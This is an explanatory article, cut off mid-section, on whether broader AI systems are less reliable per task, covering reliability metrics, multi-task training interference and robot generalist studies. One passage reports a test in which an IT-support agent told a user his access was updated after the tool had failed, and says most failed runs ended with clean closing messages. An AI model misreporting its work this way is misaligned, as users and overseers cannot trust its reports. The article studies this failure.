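# Does widening what an AI system can do make it less reliable at each task?

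## What do task scope and reliability mean, and how could one cost the other?

The task scope of an AI system is the set of tasks its operator expects it to handle, and the conditions under which it must do them. An online shop might run a program with a narrow scope that only processes refunds. The program reads the customer's request, looks up the order, checks the shop's rules, and pays the money back or declines. The same shop might give its staff an assistant with a wide scope that helps with any office work, such as reconciling spreadsheets, drafting contracts, and processing refunds. It is an open question whether the assistant would handle refunds less reliably than the refund program, and money and sometimes safety depend on the answer.

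Agents are language models that act in several steps by calling tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Companies already sell agents of very different scope. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, lists twelve chat applications with wide access to tools (e.g. ChatGPT Agent), five agents that work mainly through a browser or the user's own computer, and thirteen that carry out workflows inside a business. Two products for the same trade can also differ in scope. The index treats Claude Code as a general-purpose agent and GitHub Copilot as a narrow one for coding only.

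A system can be broad in its training or in its use. Training breadth is the number of tasks on which developers trained the model. Deployment breadth is the number of tasks, tools and permissions that an operator gives the finished model. A refund program built on a general language model has high training breadth and low deployment breadth, because the model has learned from poetry, tax law and Python, but the operator gives it access only to the order database. Deployment breadth is easy to count, at least roughly. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated customer-service test, the retail agent had fifteen tools, seven of which could change a record.

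### Autonomy and task length

Two other properties tend to grow along with scope, and either can lower reliability even if scope stays the same. One is autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without a person directing it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats autonomy and generality as separate properties of an agent. For example, AlphaGo chooses every move itself but can only play Go, while a plain chatbot will discuss any subject but takes no action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and treats autonomy as a design choice. It describes an agent with the same capability handling the same request at five levels of autonomy, which differ only in how much the user takes part.

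Scope and autonomy are hard to separate in practice. On the autonomy scale in *Characterizing AI Agents*, the level just above no autonomy is a system that can do "a single automated task", and the next is one that can do a range of them, so a system moves up the lower levels partly by widening its scope. This matters because autonomy affects how much harm a failure does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If a shop widens its agent's duties and also stops having staff review the results, more errors will reach customers even if the agent makes no more than before.

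Task length is the other confounder. Suppose each step of a job succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A ten-step refund then succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and a fifty-step office project about 61 per cent, even though the system does each step equally well. Most tests of agents have not accounted for task length. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measures how repeated success declines as tasks get longer. A fair test of scope has to compare tasks of similar length under similar supervision.

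### Three claims

"Broad systems are less reliable" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for another.

The training claim is that learning many tasks lowers a model's skill at each, because the tasks compete for the model's limited capacity or pull its parameters in different directions. Researchers call this kind of loss negative transfer, and a gain at one task from training on others positive transfer. To test the claim, an experimenter would train two models of the same size and design, one on refunds alone and the other on refunds plus a hundred other tasks, and give both the same refund requests. A fair comparison is hard to set up, because if both models see the same refund examples, the broad one gets more training overall. If the total amount of training is equal instead, the broad one sees fewer refund examples, and that alone may explain a loss.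 Comparing a general model with a fine-tuned specialist doesn't settle the question either, because the specialist is a general model with further training on one task, so it has had the broad training too.

The deployment claim is that the same model does each task less well when its operator gives it more tools and duties, because there are more wrong tools to pick, more instructions to keep track of and more rules that might seem to apply. A tester can check this by sending one model the same refund requests twice, once with only the refund tools and rules and once with the whole office's. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) samples 496 long tasks from seven existing test sets in coding, search, reasoning and tool use, and puts them into one framework for general agents. A tester can then compare an agent's success on a coding task there with its success on the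 same task in the original, coding-only setting.

The testing claim is that a broad system's reliability might be harder to demonstrate, even if the system does every task as well as a narrow one. Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of conditions. A general agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so there is no fixed distribution of demands over which to compute a failure rate.

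The refund program is much closer to the classical case. The shop can write down the program's operating domain, the stated conditions in which it may run, and can draw test cases from last year's refund requests. The systems should therefore be compared by how many trials, over how many kinds of case, each would need to support the same promised failure rate. Demonstrating a low failure rate takes a great many trials even for a single kind of case.

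Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, broad training might make a model better at handling refunds, giving it too many tools might then undo part of that gain, and the shop might be unable to measure either effect well enough to promise any level of reliability.

### What reliability consists of

Most tests of agents report only the average share of tasks that succeed. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries assess their systems, and used this to identify four properties that the average does not show.

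An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way across repeated runs under identical conditions. It is robust if it tolerates small changes, such as a reworded request, a renamed database field or a tool that times out. The group measures robustness as the success rate under the disturbance divided by the success rate without it. An agent is predictable if its stated confidence indicates how likely it is to fail. The group deliberately defines safety narrowly, as how often the agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm follows. An agent that sometimes files a document in the wrong folder can have the same success rate as one that sometimes deletes it, even though deletion usually does more harm.

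*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why warning of failure belongs on the list. In a simulated bank, an employee asked an IT-support agent to upgrade his read-only access to an internal system. The tool returned an error, but the agent told him it had updated his access. Of 79,853 failed attempts by twelve models, 85 per cent likewise ended with a clean closing message and no open question, so a user reading only the conversation would often have thought the job was done.

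For consistency of outcome, the Princeton group runs each task several times and takes p, the share of runs that succeed. The agent's score is the average over its T tasks of a simple function of p:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from one gives (2p − 1)². Over five runs, an agent that grants a valid refund every time scores 1. An agent that grants it four times scores 0.36, and one that grants it three times scores 0.04.

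An agent that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1 for outcome consistency, because the measure is meant to leave out skill. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of fifteen agents, at 16.7 per cent, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 50.3 per cent accuracy has the lowest consistency, 0.55. An early draft of the study used a faulty version of the formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's announcement of that draft, gave a range of 30 to 75 per cent for outcome consistency, which is therefore probably too low.

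The announcement distinguishes accuracy, the rate of failures, from reliability, the nature of those failures. The distinction is useful for measurement, but a customer waiting for a refund cares about both. Dependability at a task therefore has to include the per-task success rate, which is the share of attempts at that task that succeed, as well as the four properties.

### Success on every attempt

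Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, a measure that combines success with consistency. It is the chance that a system succeeds on all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming problems where automatic tests can reject bad attempts, but in customer service nobody filters them out, so every attempt reaches a customer.

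Suppose two systems both average 90 per cent over a set of tasks. System A always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. System B has a 90 per cent chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. On pass^8, which measures how often all eight attempts at a task succeed, A still averages 90 per cent because its result on a given task never changes, while B averages 0.9^8, or 43 per cent. B does better on pass@8, which requires only one success in eight attempts. It scores almost 100 per cent, while A stays at 90.

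Restricting a system to fewer tasks makes it more reliable to the extent that its failures cluster in tasks that someone can identify beforehand. A's operator can remove the one task it fails on and A will never fail on the rest, but removing tasks from B won't lower its failure rate, because B fails equally often on every task.

Real models differ in just this way. Li and colleagues ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with twenty attempts at each. Two of the models had almost the same average:

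| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| pass^20 | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| Tasks solved on all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved on some attempts | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra is close to System A, and Kimi-K3 is closer to System B. Deployment breadth cannot explain this difference, because both models had the same tasks and tools.

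### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first test, GAIA, has 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and running code, in no fixed pattern. The second was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent with a set list of tools helps a simulated customer change or cancel a booking. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times, with output randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. The group then reworded each task five ways, gave each tool call a 20 per cent chance of hitting a fault, and altered data formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was.

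Accuracy rose strongly over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide a rare disaster. Reliability improved moderately on the structured airline tasks and barely at all on the open-ended GAIA benchmark. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

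Some of that flatness comes from how the score works. Robustness on the tracker already runs from 0.84 to 0.99, so a third of the index has little room to rise. The measures also exclude accuracy as far as possible, so a model that solves far more tasks than its predecessor can get nearly the same score, even though anyone using it would call it more dependable. The study gives stronger evidence for the claim that consistency and warning of failure lag behind skill than for the claim that agents have hardly become more dependable.

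No agent did the same task in both settings, so the gap between the two tests could reflect the breadth of the setting, the tasks in it, or both. The authors suggest that structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while open-ended ones offer more ways to fail, but they add that difficulty or the test protocol may also contribute. Their breakdown of GAIA by difficulty does not settle the cause. On harder questions, the agents' confidence predicted success somewhat less well, but robustness showed no systematic relation to difficulty, and consistency improved with difficulty for some models and worsened for others.

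The study also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that this may be because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem, and so varies more from run to run. Widening what a system can do could make it less consistent in the same way. But the study did not test this, because it did not vary the range of tasks the models could do.

### The task-mix fallacy

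Comparing averages over different sets of tasks can show a drop in reliability even when no task has got worse. Suppose a system does ten tasks, each with a success rate of 99 per cent, and its operator adds ten harder tasks, which it does at 80 per cent. The average falls from 99 to 89.5 per cent, and someone who sees only the average could wrongly conclude that widening the scope made the system worse at its original tasks. The average can also hide a real loss. If the success rate on each of ten tasks falls from 90 to 85 per cent while ten easy tasks at 99 per cent are added, the average rises to 92 per cent even though the system has become less reliable at every original task.

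The effect can be large with real models. In tests by Li and colleagues, Kimi-K3 succeeded on 82.2 per cent of attempts at retail tasks and 41.4 per cent of attempts at the bank's IT-support tasks. A company that used it only for retail would see a success rate of 82.2 per cent, while one that used it for all five businesses in the test would see 57.4 per cent, even though the model, its retail tools and its success at retail tasks were the same in both cases. To learn whether the extra duties had made the model less reliable at retail, the company would have to compare its success rate on retail tasks alone before and after it added the other work.

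## Why would training on many tasks make a model worse, or better, at each?

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. The tasks a model learns share most of these weights, so a change that makes the model better at handling refunds can also make it better or worse at drafting contracts. In *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, Crawshaw (2020) says that training on several tasks together may help a model learn faster, need less data and overfit less, meaning it learns fewer quirks of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Crawshaw adds that choosing which tasks to train together is itself a difficult problem.

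### Conflicting updates

Developers train a model in many small steps. At each step, a program measures the model's loss, a score for how wrong its answers are, and calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The program then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. When a model is learning several tasks, each task has its own best direction, and the program moves the weights along the average of those directions.

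In a model with only two weights, training on refunds alone might move the weights by g₁ = (1, 0), and training on contract drafting alone by g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Training on both equally would move them by the average, (0.2, 0.4). For small steps, a task improves in proportion to the dot product of its own direction and the step taken. For refunds that is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.2, and for drafting it is also 0.2. Either task would get 1 if trained alone, so each improves a fifth as fast when they are trained together.

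Now suppose drafting's direction is (−2, 0). The average step is then (−0.5, 0), which makes the model worse at refunds. Drafting improves twice as much as refunds worsens, so the total loss still falls, and a developer who watches only the total would see normal progress.

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two tasks' gradients conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. They point out that conflict alone does no harm, because the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. They hypothesize that conflict becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. The dominant task then gains less from a step than its slope implies, and the other task loses more.

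Gradient sizes differ widely between tasks in language models. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When a 7-billion-parameter model learned three kinds of mathematics together, simple arithmetic had gradients up to 5.7 times as large as the others, yet the model improved least at arithmetic in the second half of training. Giving more training to tasks with large gradients lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons.

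The angle between two tasks' gradients is a poor guide to whether training on one will harm the other. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, updated a model on mathematics and then on chat, and measured the damage to mathematics. The two gradients agreed in nine of sixteen trials, but some of those trials still showed substantial damage. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found one likely reason. The gradients for mathematics and question answering conflicted in some parts of the network and agreed in others. These effects cancelled out, so the gradients over the whole network stayed close to a right angle, which would suggest no interaction.

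### Limited capacity

A large enough network could keep conflicting tasks apart by using different weights for each, but a small one has less room to do so. Multilingual models were an early demonstration, since each language is roughly its own task. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence followed from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially on languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Adding more languages lowered accuracy on all languages, and the average fell from 71.8 per cent with 7 languages to 67.7 per cent with 100. The researchers called this the curse of multilinguality. A wider network let a 30-language model match the 7-language one, but an even wider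 100-language model still did worse, partly because every model had the same fixed vocabulary.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, have since measured the effect over 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on each language with a formula:

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text per language. L∞ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent 0.11 means extra languages take up capacity, while −0.04 means each language needs slightly less text of its own because the model learns something useful from the others.

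According to this formula, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text. The amount of text per language falls by 32 per cent. Training takes about 3.8 times as much computation, nearly as much as training four narrower models that each cover a quarter of the languages. On these figures, the curse is mild, and a developer can avoid it by training a larger model.

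### Forgetting

Developers often add skills to a model one after another. Later training doesn't directly reward the model for keeping an earlier skill, and it may change the weights that skill depends on.

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding, then mathematics, then question answering and finally creative writing. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 57.7 at the end. A short return to mathematics training raised the score to 66.0 and changed the other skills little, so the model had kept most of what it had learned. The group also tried to repair the model without further training, by looking for places in the model that both mathematics and question answering used and that the later training had pushed in a conflicting direction. Undoing the changes at a selected 1.3 per cent of places recovered a fifth of the mathematics performance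 lost during question-answering training, while undoing the same number at random recovered none. These results come from single training runs, although a second family of models showed the same pattern with a smaller loss.

Whether two tasks help or harm each other can also depend on the order in which a model learns them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found that a model trained on science scored 38.3 per cent on a science test, but fell to 25.4 per cent after further training on mathematics. When the model learned mathematics first, it reached 40.8 per cent in science and kept its mathematics score.

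### Averaging incompatible answers

Two tasks may call for different answers to inputs that look the same. Suppose one shop accepts returns for 14 days and another for 30, and a model learns from both shops' records without being told which shop each record comes from. If its training minimises squared error, its best prediction is 22 days, which is wrong for both. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of loss to train a model to control simulated robots. Under such a loss, if one task needs a move to the left and another an equal move to the right, a model that can't tell the tasks apart will stay still.

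A language model instead learns a probability for each possible next word, so it might answer "14 days" about half the time and "30 days" the other half. That would make it inconsistent as well as inaccurate.

The remedy is to label the task. Yu and colleagues give the network a code for each task, and Kong and colleagues start the input with a short recorded example of the task. For a language model, the shop's name and returns policy in the prompt can serve as the label.

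However, a label may not stop habits from spreading between tasks. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and puzzles, found that training a base model on code alone could make its output so rigid that graders had trouble extracting its answers to other kinds of questions.

Part of the measured loss therefore came from how the model presented its output, though a company whose software reads that output would still count it as a failure.

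### Why pooling helps when data are scarce

Positive transfer can be illustrated with a simple estimate. Suppose a shop wants to know how long customers take, on average, to return a certain product, and it has records of n past returns. If individual returns vary with variance σ², an estimate from those records alone has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The shop could instead pool the records of K products, with n returns each. Random error falls to σ²/(Kn), but the estimate is now off by b, the difference between this product's true average and the pool's:

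specialist's error = σ²/n
pooled error = b² + σ²/(Kn)

Suppose σ² = 1 and K = 20. With 10 returns per product, the specialist's error is 0.1 and the pooled error is b² + 0.005, so pooling is better if b² is under 0.095. With 1,000 returns per product, the specialist already has nearly all the data it needs, so the products must be far more alike for pooling to help, with b² under 0.00095. Breadth therefore helps most where a task has few examples of its own. A real network can share some weights and keep others mostly for one task, so its error need not include all of b².

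Longpre and colleagues found a similar pattern in languages. For building a model for one language, further training of a multilingual model worked better than starting from scratch when training on fewer than about 144 billion tokens (pieces of words). Above about 283 billion, starting from scratch worked better, and between the two the better choice depended on the language.

The similarity between languages matters as well as the amount of data. The same group scored how much training on one language helps with another, with zero meaning no effect. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and pairs that don't averaged −0.39, so the typical pair interfered, but less so when the two shared a script. Urdu and Pashto interfered significantly with every other language in the comparison despite having little text, so scarce data alone does not guarantee a gain. Help was also often one-sided,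 and across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A.

### Joint training compared with separate training

Three studies from 2026 test the training claim fairly directly by comparing reinforcement learning on one domain with reinforcement learning on several at once. Each used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives scores out of 100. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) used nine tests, and the table shows one per domain.

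| Study | Domain | Trained on this domain only | Trained on all domains together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Mathematics | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| | Coding | 52.7 | 48.6 |
| | Question answering | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| | Creative writing | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| | Science | 38.3 | 40.0 |
| | Logic puzzles | 88.1 | 95.4 |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Mathematics | 70.4 | 73.4 |
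| | Coding | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| | Science | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| | Following instructions | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| | Tool use | 59.1 | 60.7 |

Most differences are a few points in either direction. Coding scores were lower with joint training in both studies that measured them, while mathematics scores were lower in two studies and higher in one. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the joint model did better than the specialists on six of the nine tests, even though it had about half as much training per domain. It trained for 1,000 steps across five domains, while each specialist trained for 400 steps on one.

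Training on many tasks can also make larger models worse at some of them. When Lin and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on four domains together, its coding score fell from 33.1 to 26.0, below where it had started, while mathematics and chat improved.

These experiments vary only the last stage of training, so every specialist in the table had already been trained broadly. *To Mix or To Merge* also reports that joint training severely weakened the model's ability to check the steps of its own reasoning. The scores do not show this weakness, and the model's final answers were still mostly as good or better.

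### The dispute over gradient surgery

Yu and colleagues proposed gradient surgery, a method that checks each pair of tasks and, where their gradients conflict, removes from each the part that opposes the other. In the two-weight example, the direction for refunds becomes (0.64, 0.48) and the direction for drafting becomes (0, 0.8). The average is (0.32, 0.64), so each task improves at 0.32 of the rate it would if trained alone, up from 0.2. On 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, a model trained this way learned about 70 per cent, while an ordinary shared model learned fewer than half. Separate models also learned 70 per cent, but they needed about 15 million more samples.

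The example also shows why others doubted the method. The new step, (0.32, 0.64), points in the same direction as the old one and is 1.6 times as long, so a developer could get the same result by taking larger steps. The direction does change when the gradients differ in size, but Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) proved in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that surgery always amounts to giving the tasks different weights in the total. They also compared surgery and several rival methods with simply adding up the losses, aided by standard techniques such as penalties on large model weights. None of the special methods consistently beat the simple one. On the 50 robot-arm tasks, the simple method took about 15 hours, while surgery and two of its rivals took more than a week.

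Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached much the same conclusion in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, using large experiments on language and vision at Google. They found that special methods gave no gain over ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods mainly prevent overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do. They allow that plain training may fall short in settings they did not test.

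Reinforcement learning of language models may be one of those settings. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a form of surgery applied to separate parts of the network raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average from 43.0 to 45.6. On an 8-billion-parameter model it lowered the average from 35.1 to 32.7, and coding fell from 21.2 to 8.8. A simple penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the smaller model's average to 37.0 but made almost no difference to the larger one. The group's own method favours one domain at each step and discourages the model from reversing the previous step's changes. It had the highest average on both models, 48.2 on the larger and 37.4 on the smaller. Special methods can evidently help, but a developer can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

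### Larger models and separate experts

If tasks compete for capacity, a larger network should help. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that a plain network matched or beat several designs built for multi-task learning when it had as many parameters as those designs. Large networks also lost some of their ability to keep learning when trained on few tasks, but not when trained on more.

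Kong and colleagues found a limit to this remedy. With 1.5 million parameters, their model scored 82.4 on 10 simulated control tasks and 61.5 on 160. With 173 million, it scored 88.2 and 71.7, so the larger model still did worse on 160 tasks than the small one did on 10. They drew the smaller task sets at random from the same 160, so the drop probably doesn't come from adding harder tasks. The two studies may disagree because McLean and colleagues used one robot arm with the same controls for every task, while Kong and colleagues mixed arm tasks with walking and balancing, which have less in common.

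A mixture of experts divides part of the network into blocks, called experts, and a small router sets how much each one contributes to an answer. In principle, this keeps tasks from interfering with each other. Kong and colleagues found that adding experts alone helped little, and gradients inside the experts conflicted even more than before. Performance improved substantially when they assigned each expert a small group of tasks and trained the shared network, the experts and the router in turn. The 30-billion-parameter model that lost coding skill in tests by Lin and colleagues was also a mixture of experts, so the design alone doesn't prevent interference.

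Developers can also train a separate specialist for each domain and combine them afterwards. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the best way to combine them was to train one model to imitate all five specialists, which averaged 61.6 over the nine tests. Joint training averaged 61.2 and used 58 per cent as much computing time.

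## Do robots trained on many tasks do each one less reliably?

A robot policy is the program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. Many laboratories now produce policies by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to predict the person's movements. Every specialist in the language-model experiments above had already learned from general text, but a laboratory can train a useful robot policy on one task alone. It can then compare that single-task policy with a fine-tuned specialist and with a generalist, which does many tasks without further training for any of them.

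The TRI LBM Team made this three-way comparison at Toyota Research Institute in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The team trained a generalist to control a pair of robot arms at a table, using about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. About 545 of those hours, mostly recorded by the institute, covered 532 tasks, and the rest came from public collections. The single-task models had the same network design, but each learned from demonstrations of only one task. The part of the network that processes images had already been trained on captioned pictures, so even the single-task models had a small head start.

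The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The people running the real trials did not know which policy they were testing, and the order was random. Before each trial, they matched the scene to a reference picture so that every policy faced the same starting arrangement. Each policy had 50 real or about 200 simulated attempts per task in each set of conditions. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50 per cent, so that differences would be easy to see. The results therefore show which kind of policy is better much more clearly than they show how dependable any of them could become.

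### With and without fine-tuning

The table covers tasks that the generalist was trained on. It shows the number of comparisons in which each kind of broad model did better or worse than the single-task model by a statistically clear margin.

| Model and conditions | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned specialist, real robot, usual conditions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned specialist, real robot, changed conditions | 2 | 3 | 0 |
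| Fine-tuned specialist, simulation, usual conditions | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned specialist, simulation, changed conditions | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Generalist, real robot, all conditions | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Generalist, simulation, usual conditions | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Generalist, simulation, changed conditions | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Broad training followed by fine-tuning almost never hurt performance. Without fine-tuning, the generalist never beat a single-task model on a real robot and lost to it in three of eight comparisons. A finding of "no clear difference" doesn't show that two policies are equally reliable, because with 50 attempts each, the test would often miss a ten-point difference.

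The Toyota team also reported a bug that may have hurt the generalist's performance. Before training, they rescaled the movements in each dataset to a common range, but a coding error rescaled some of them with another dataset's numbers. They found the error after finishing the trials, and repeating the ones on real robots would have cost too much. In a smaller check in simulation, fixing the error made little difference under usual conditions and improved results under changed ones. The bug may therefore explain some of the generalist's losses on real robots, but finding out how much would require running those trials again.

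A robot model trained on many tasks can fail by starting the wrong one, which a single-task model cannot do because it has learned only one task. Some demonstrations began with a brief pause, which taught models to hesitate at the start. When the team removed these pauses, single-task models improved in simulation, but the multi-task model more often started a task that nobody had asked for.

Fine-tuning could also make a model less reliable. In simulation, the fine-tuned specialist turned a cup upside down in only 33.5 per cent of attempts, a rate well below those of both the generalist and the single-task model. In 89 of its 200 attempts, the robot never moved. The problem did not appear when the team changed the lighting and textures, so a developer who tested only one set of conditions could easily have missed or overestimated it.

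### Scarce data and changed conditions

The case for broad training was stronger on new tasks. The Toyota team devised five long real-world tasks that were not in the generalist's training data. In one, the robot had to core an apple, draw a knife from its sheath, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it away. Generalists fine-tuned for each task succeeded clearly more often than single-task models on two of the five tasks and completed more of the steps on four. The single-task model for setting a breakfast table never completed the job, and a generalist fine-tuned on 15 per cent of that model's demonstrations did better.

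Overall, the team estimates that a fine-tuned specialist needs only a fifth to a third as much data as a single-task model to perform equally well. This fits the earlier estimate of when pooling data helps.

Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa365*, found the same pattern in simulated kitchens. They trained a model on 300 kitchen tasks and then fine-tuned it on groups of 16 to 18 target tasks. With 50 demonstrations per target task, the broad training raised average success from 21.0 to 35.9 per cent. With 500, it raised average success from 43.7 to 51.1 per cent, about half the gain. The table gives success rates with 500 demonstrations per task, except in the column for broad training alone.

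| Target tasks | Broad training only | Target tasks only | Broad training, then target tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills | 41.9% | 60.6% | 68.5% |
| Sequences of skills, in the broad training | 0.0% | 35.0% | 40.6% |
| Sequences of skills, not in the broad training | 0.2% | 33.3% | 42.1% |
| Average | 15.1% | 43.7% | 51.1% |

In unfamiliar kitchens, the broad model alone was almost useless for sequences, even those it had practised. Yet the same training made a narrower model better at all three kinds of task. All of these models do more than one task, so the experiment compares broader models with narrower ones.

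Broad training also helps a policy cope with distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. In simulation, the Toyota team changed the lighting, the camera positions and the colours and textures of objects. On real robots, they added unfamiliar objects and clutter or moved the task to another robot. Success rates fell on most tasks, but they fell more for single-task models. As the first table shows, fine-tuned specialists had a clear lead over single-task models on 3 of 16 simulated tasks under usual conditions and on 10 under changed ones. A robot working in people's homes will face such changes every day, so this is probably the best argument in the study for broad training.

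### A generalist that matched its maker's specialists

In April 2026 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that a generalist model performed about as well as specialist models without fine-tuning. The generalist, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7*, has about 5 billion parameters and takes camera images and written instructions as input. The company compared it with its π\*0.6 specialists, separate versions of an earlier model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to make espresso, fold laundry or build cardboard boxes. The generalist had similar success rates on all of these jobs, and it completed more jobs per hour than the specialists at building boxes and folding a varied load of laundry. On other tasks, such as peeling vegetables and replacing a bin bag, it performed nearly as well as specialists fine-tuned on demonstrations.

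The main change was in how the company labelled its data. The recordings included clumsy, slow and failed attempts as well as good ones. A network that imitates all of them without distinction may average them, as in the example of the two shops' returns policies. The company therefore added three labels to the recordings:

- the attempt's length, as a measure of speed
- a quality score from 1 to 5
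- whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment

In use, the operator asks for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15 per cent of recordings reached. This means the model can learn from bad attempts without imitating them when the operator wants a good one.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training a version without them. It did worse on every task they tried, and the loss was largest in jobs completed per hour. They also trained eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the recordings or all of them, each with and without labels. Each addition of poorer recordings improved the model trained with labels, but could make the one trained without them worse. Some of the harm people attribute to breadth may therefore come from mixing good and bad examples of the same task.

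Unlike the RoboCasa365 results above, a further experiment separated the effects of the data's variety and amount. The company trained one model without the fifth of its data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first model did much worse than the second on simple tasks that neither had practised, such as wiping a pair of headphones.

The generalist had learned from the specialists it matched, so the draw is weaker evidence for broad training than it would otherwise be. Its training data included attempts that the π\*0.6 models made during their own reinforcement learning. Performance fell on every task in the comparison when the company left out all recordings of robots working autonomously in earlier tests, including those attempts. The result shows that one network can hold several specialists' skills with little or no loss, but not that a company could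 have skipped training the specialists.

The specialists were also built on an older model. The generalist had newer features, including a memory of recent camera images. A version of the generalist fine-tuned only for espresso might have beaten both the generalist and the espresso specialist. The company did the testing itself.

For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recruited evaluators at seven universities for outside tests of seven generalist policies. The evaluators chose their own tasks and rooms and compared two policies at a time without knowing which was which. When checked against 4,284 robot runs, the resulting ranking was more accurate than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. But the tests included no specialists, and the ranking shows only which policies evaluators preferred, so even the top-ranked policy could fail often.

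### Practice on one task or on 144

Physical Intelligence's comparison changed several things at once. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started every run from the same model and varied the number of tasks it practised. The model, an earlier Physical Intelligence generalist called π0.5, practised picking up objects in simulated homes. Each task was to pick up one object in one scene, such as a ladle in a particular kitchen. The model practised 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks in separate runs. The tasks for every run were chosen so that the model succeeded about 30 per cent of the time before practising.

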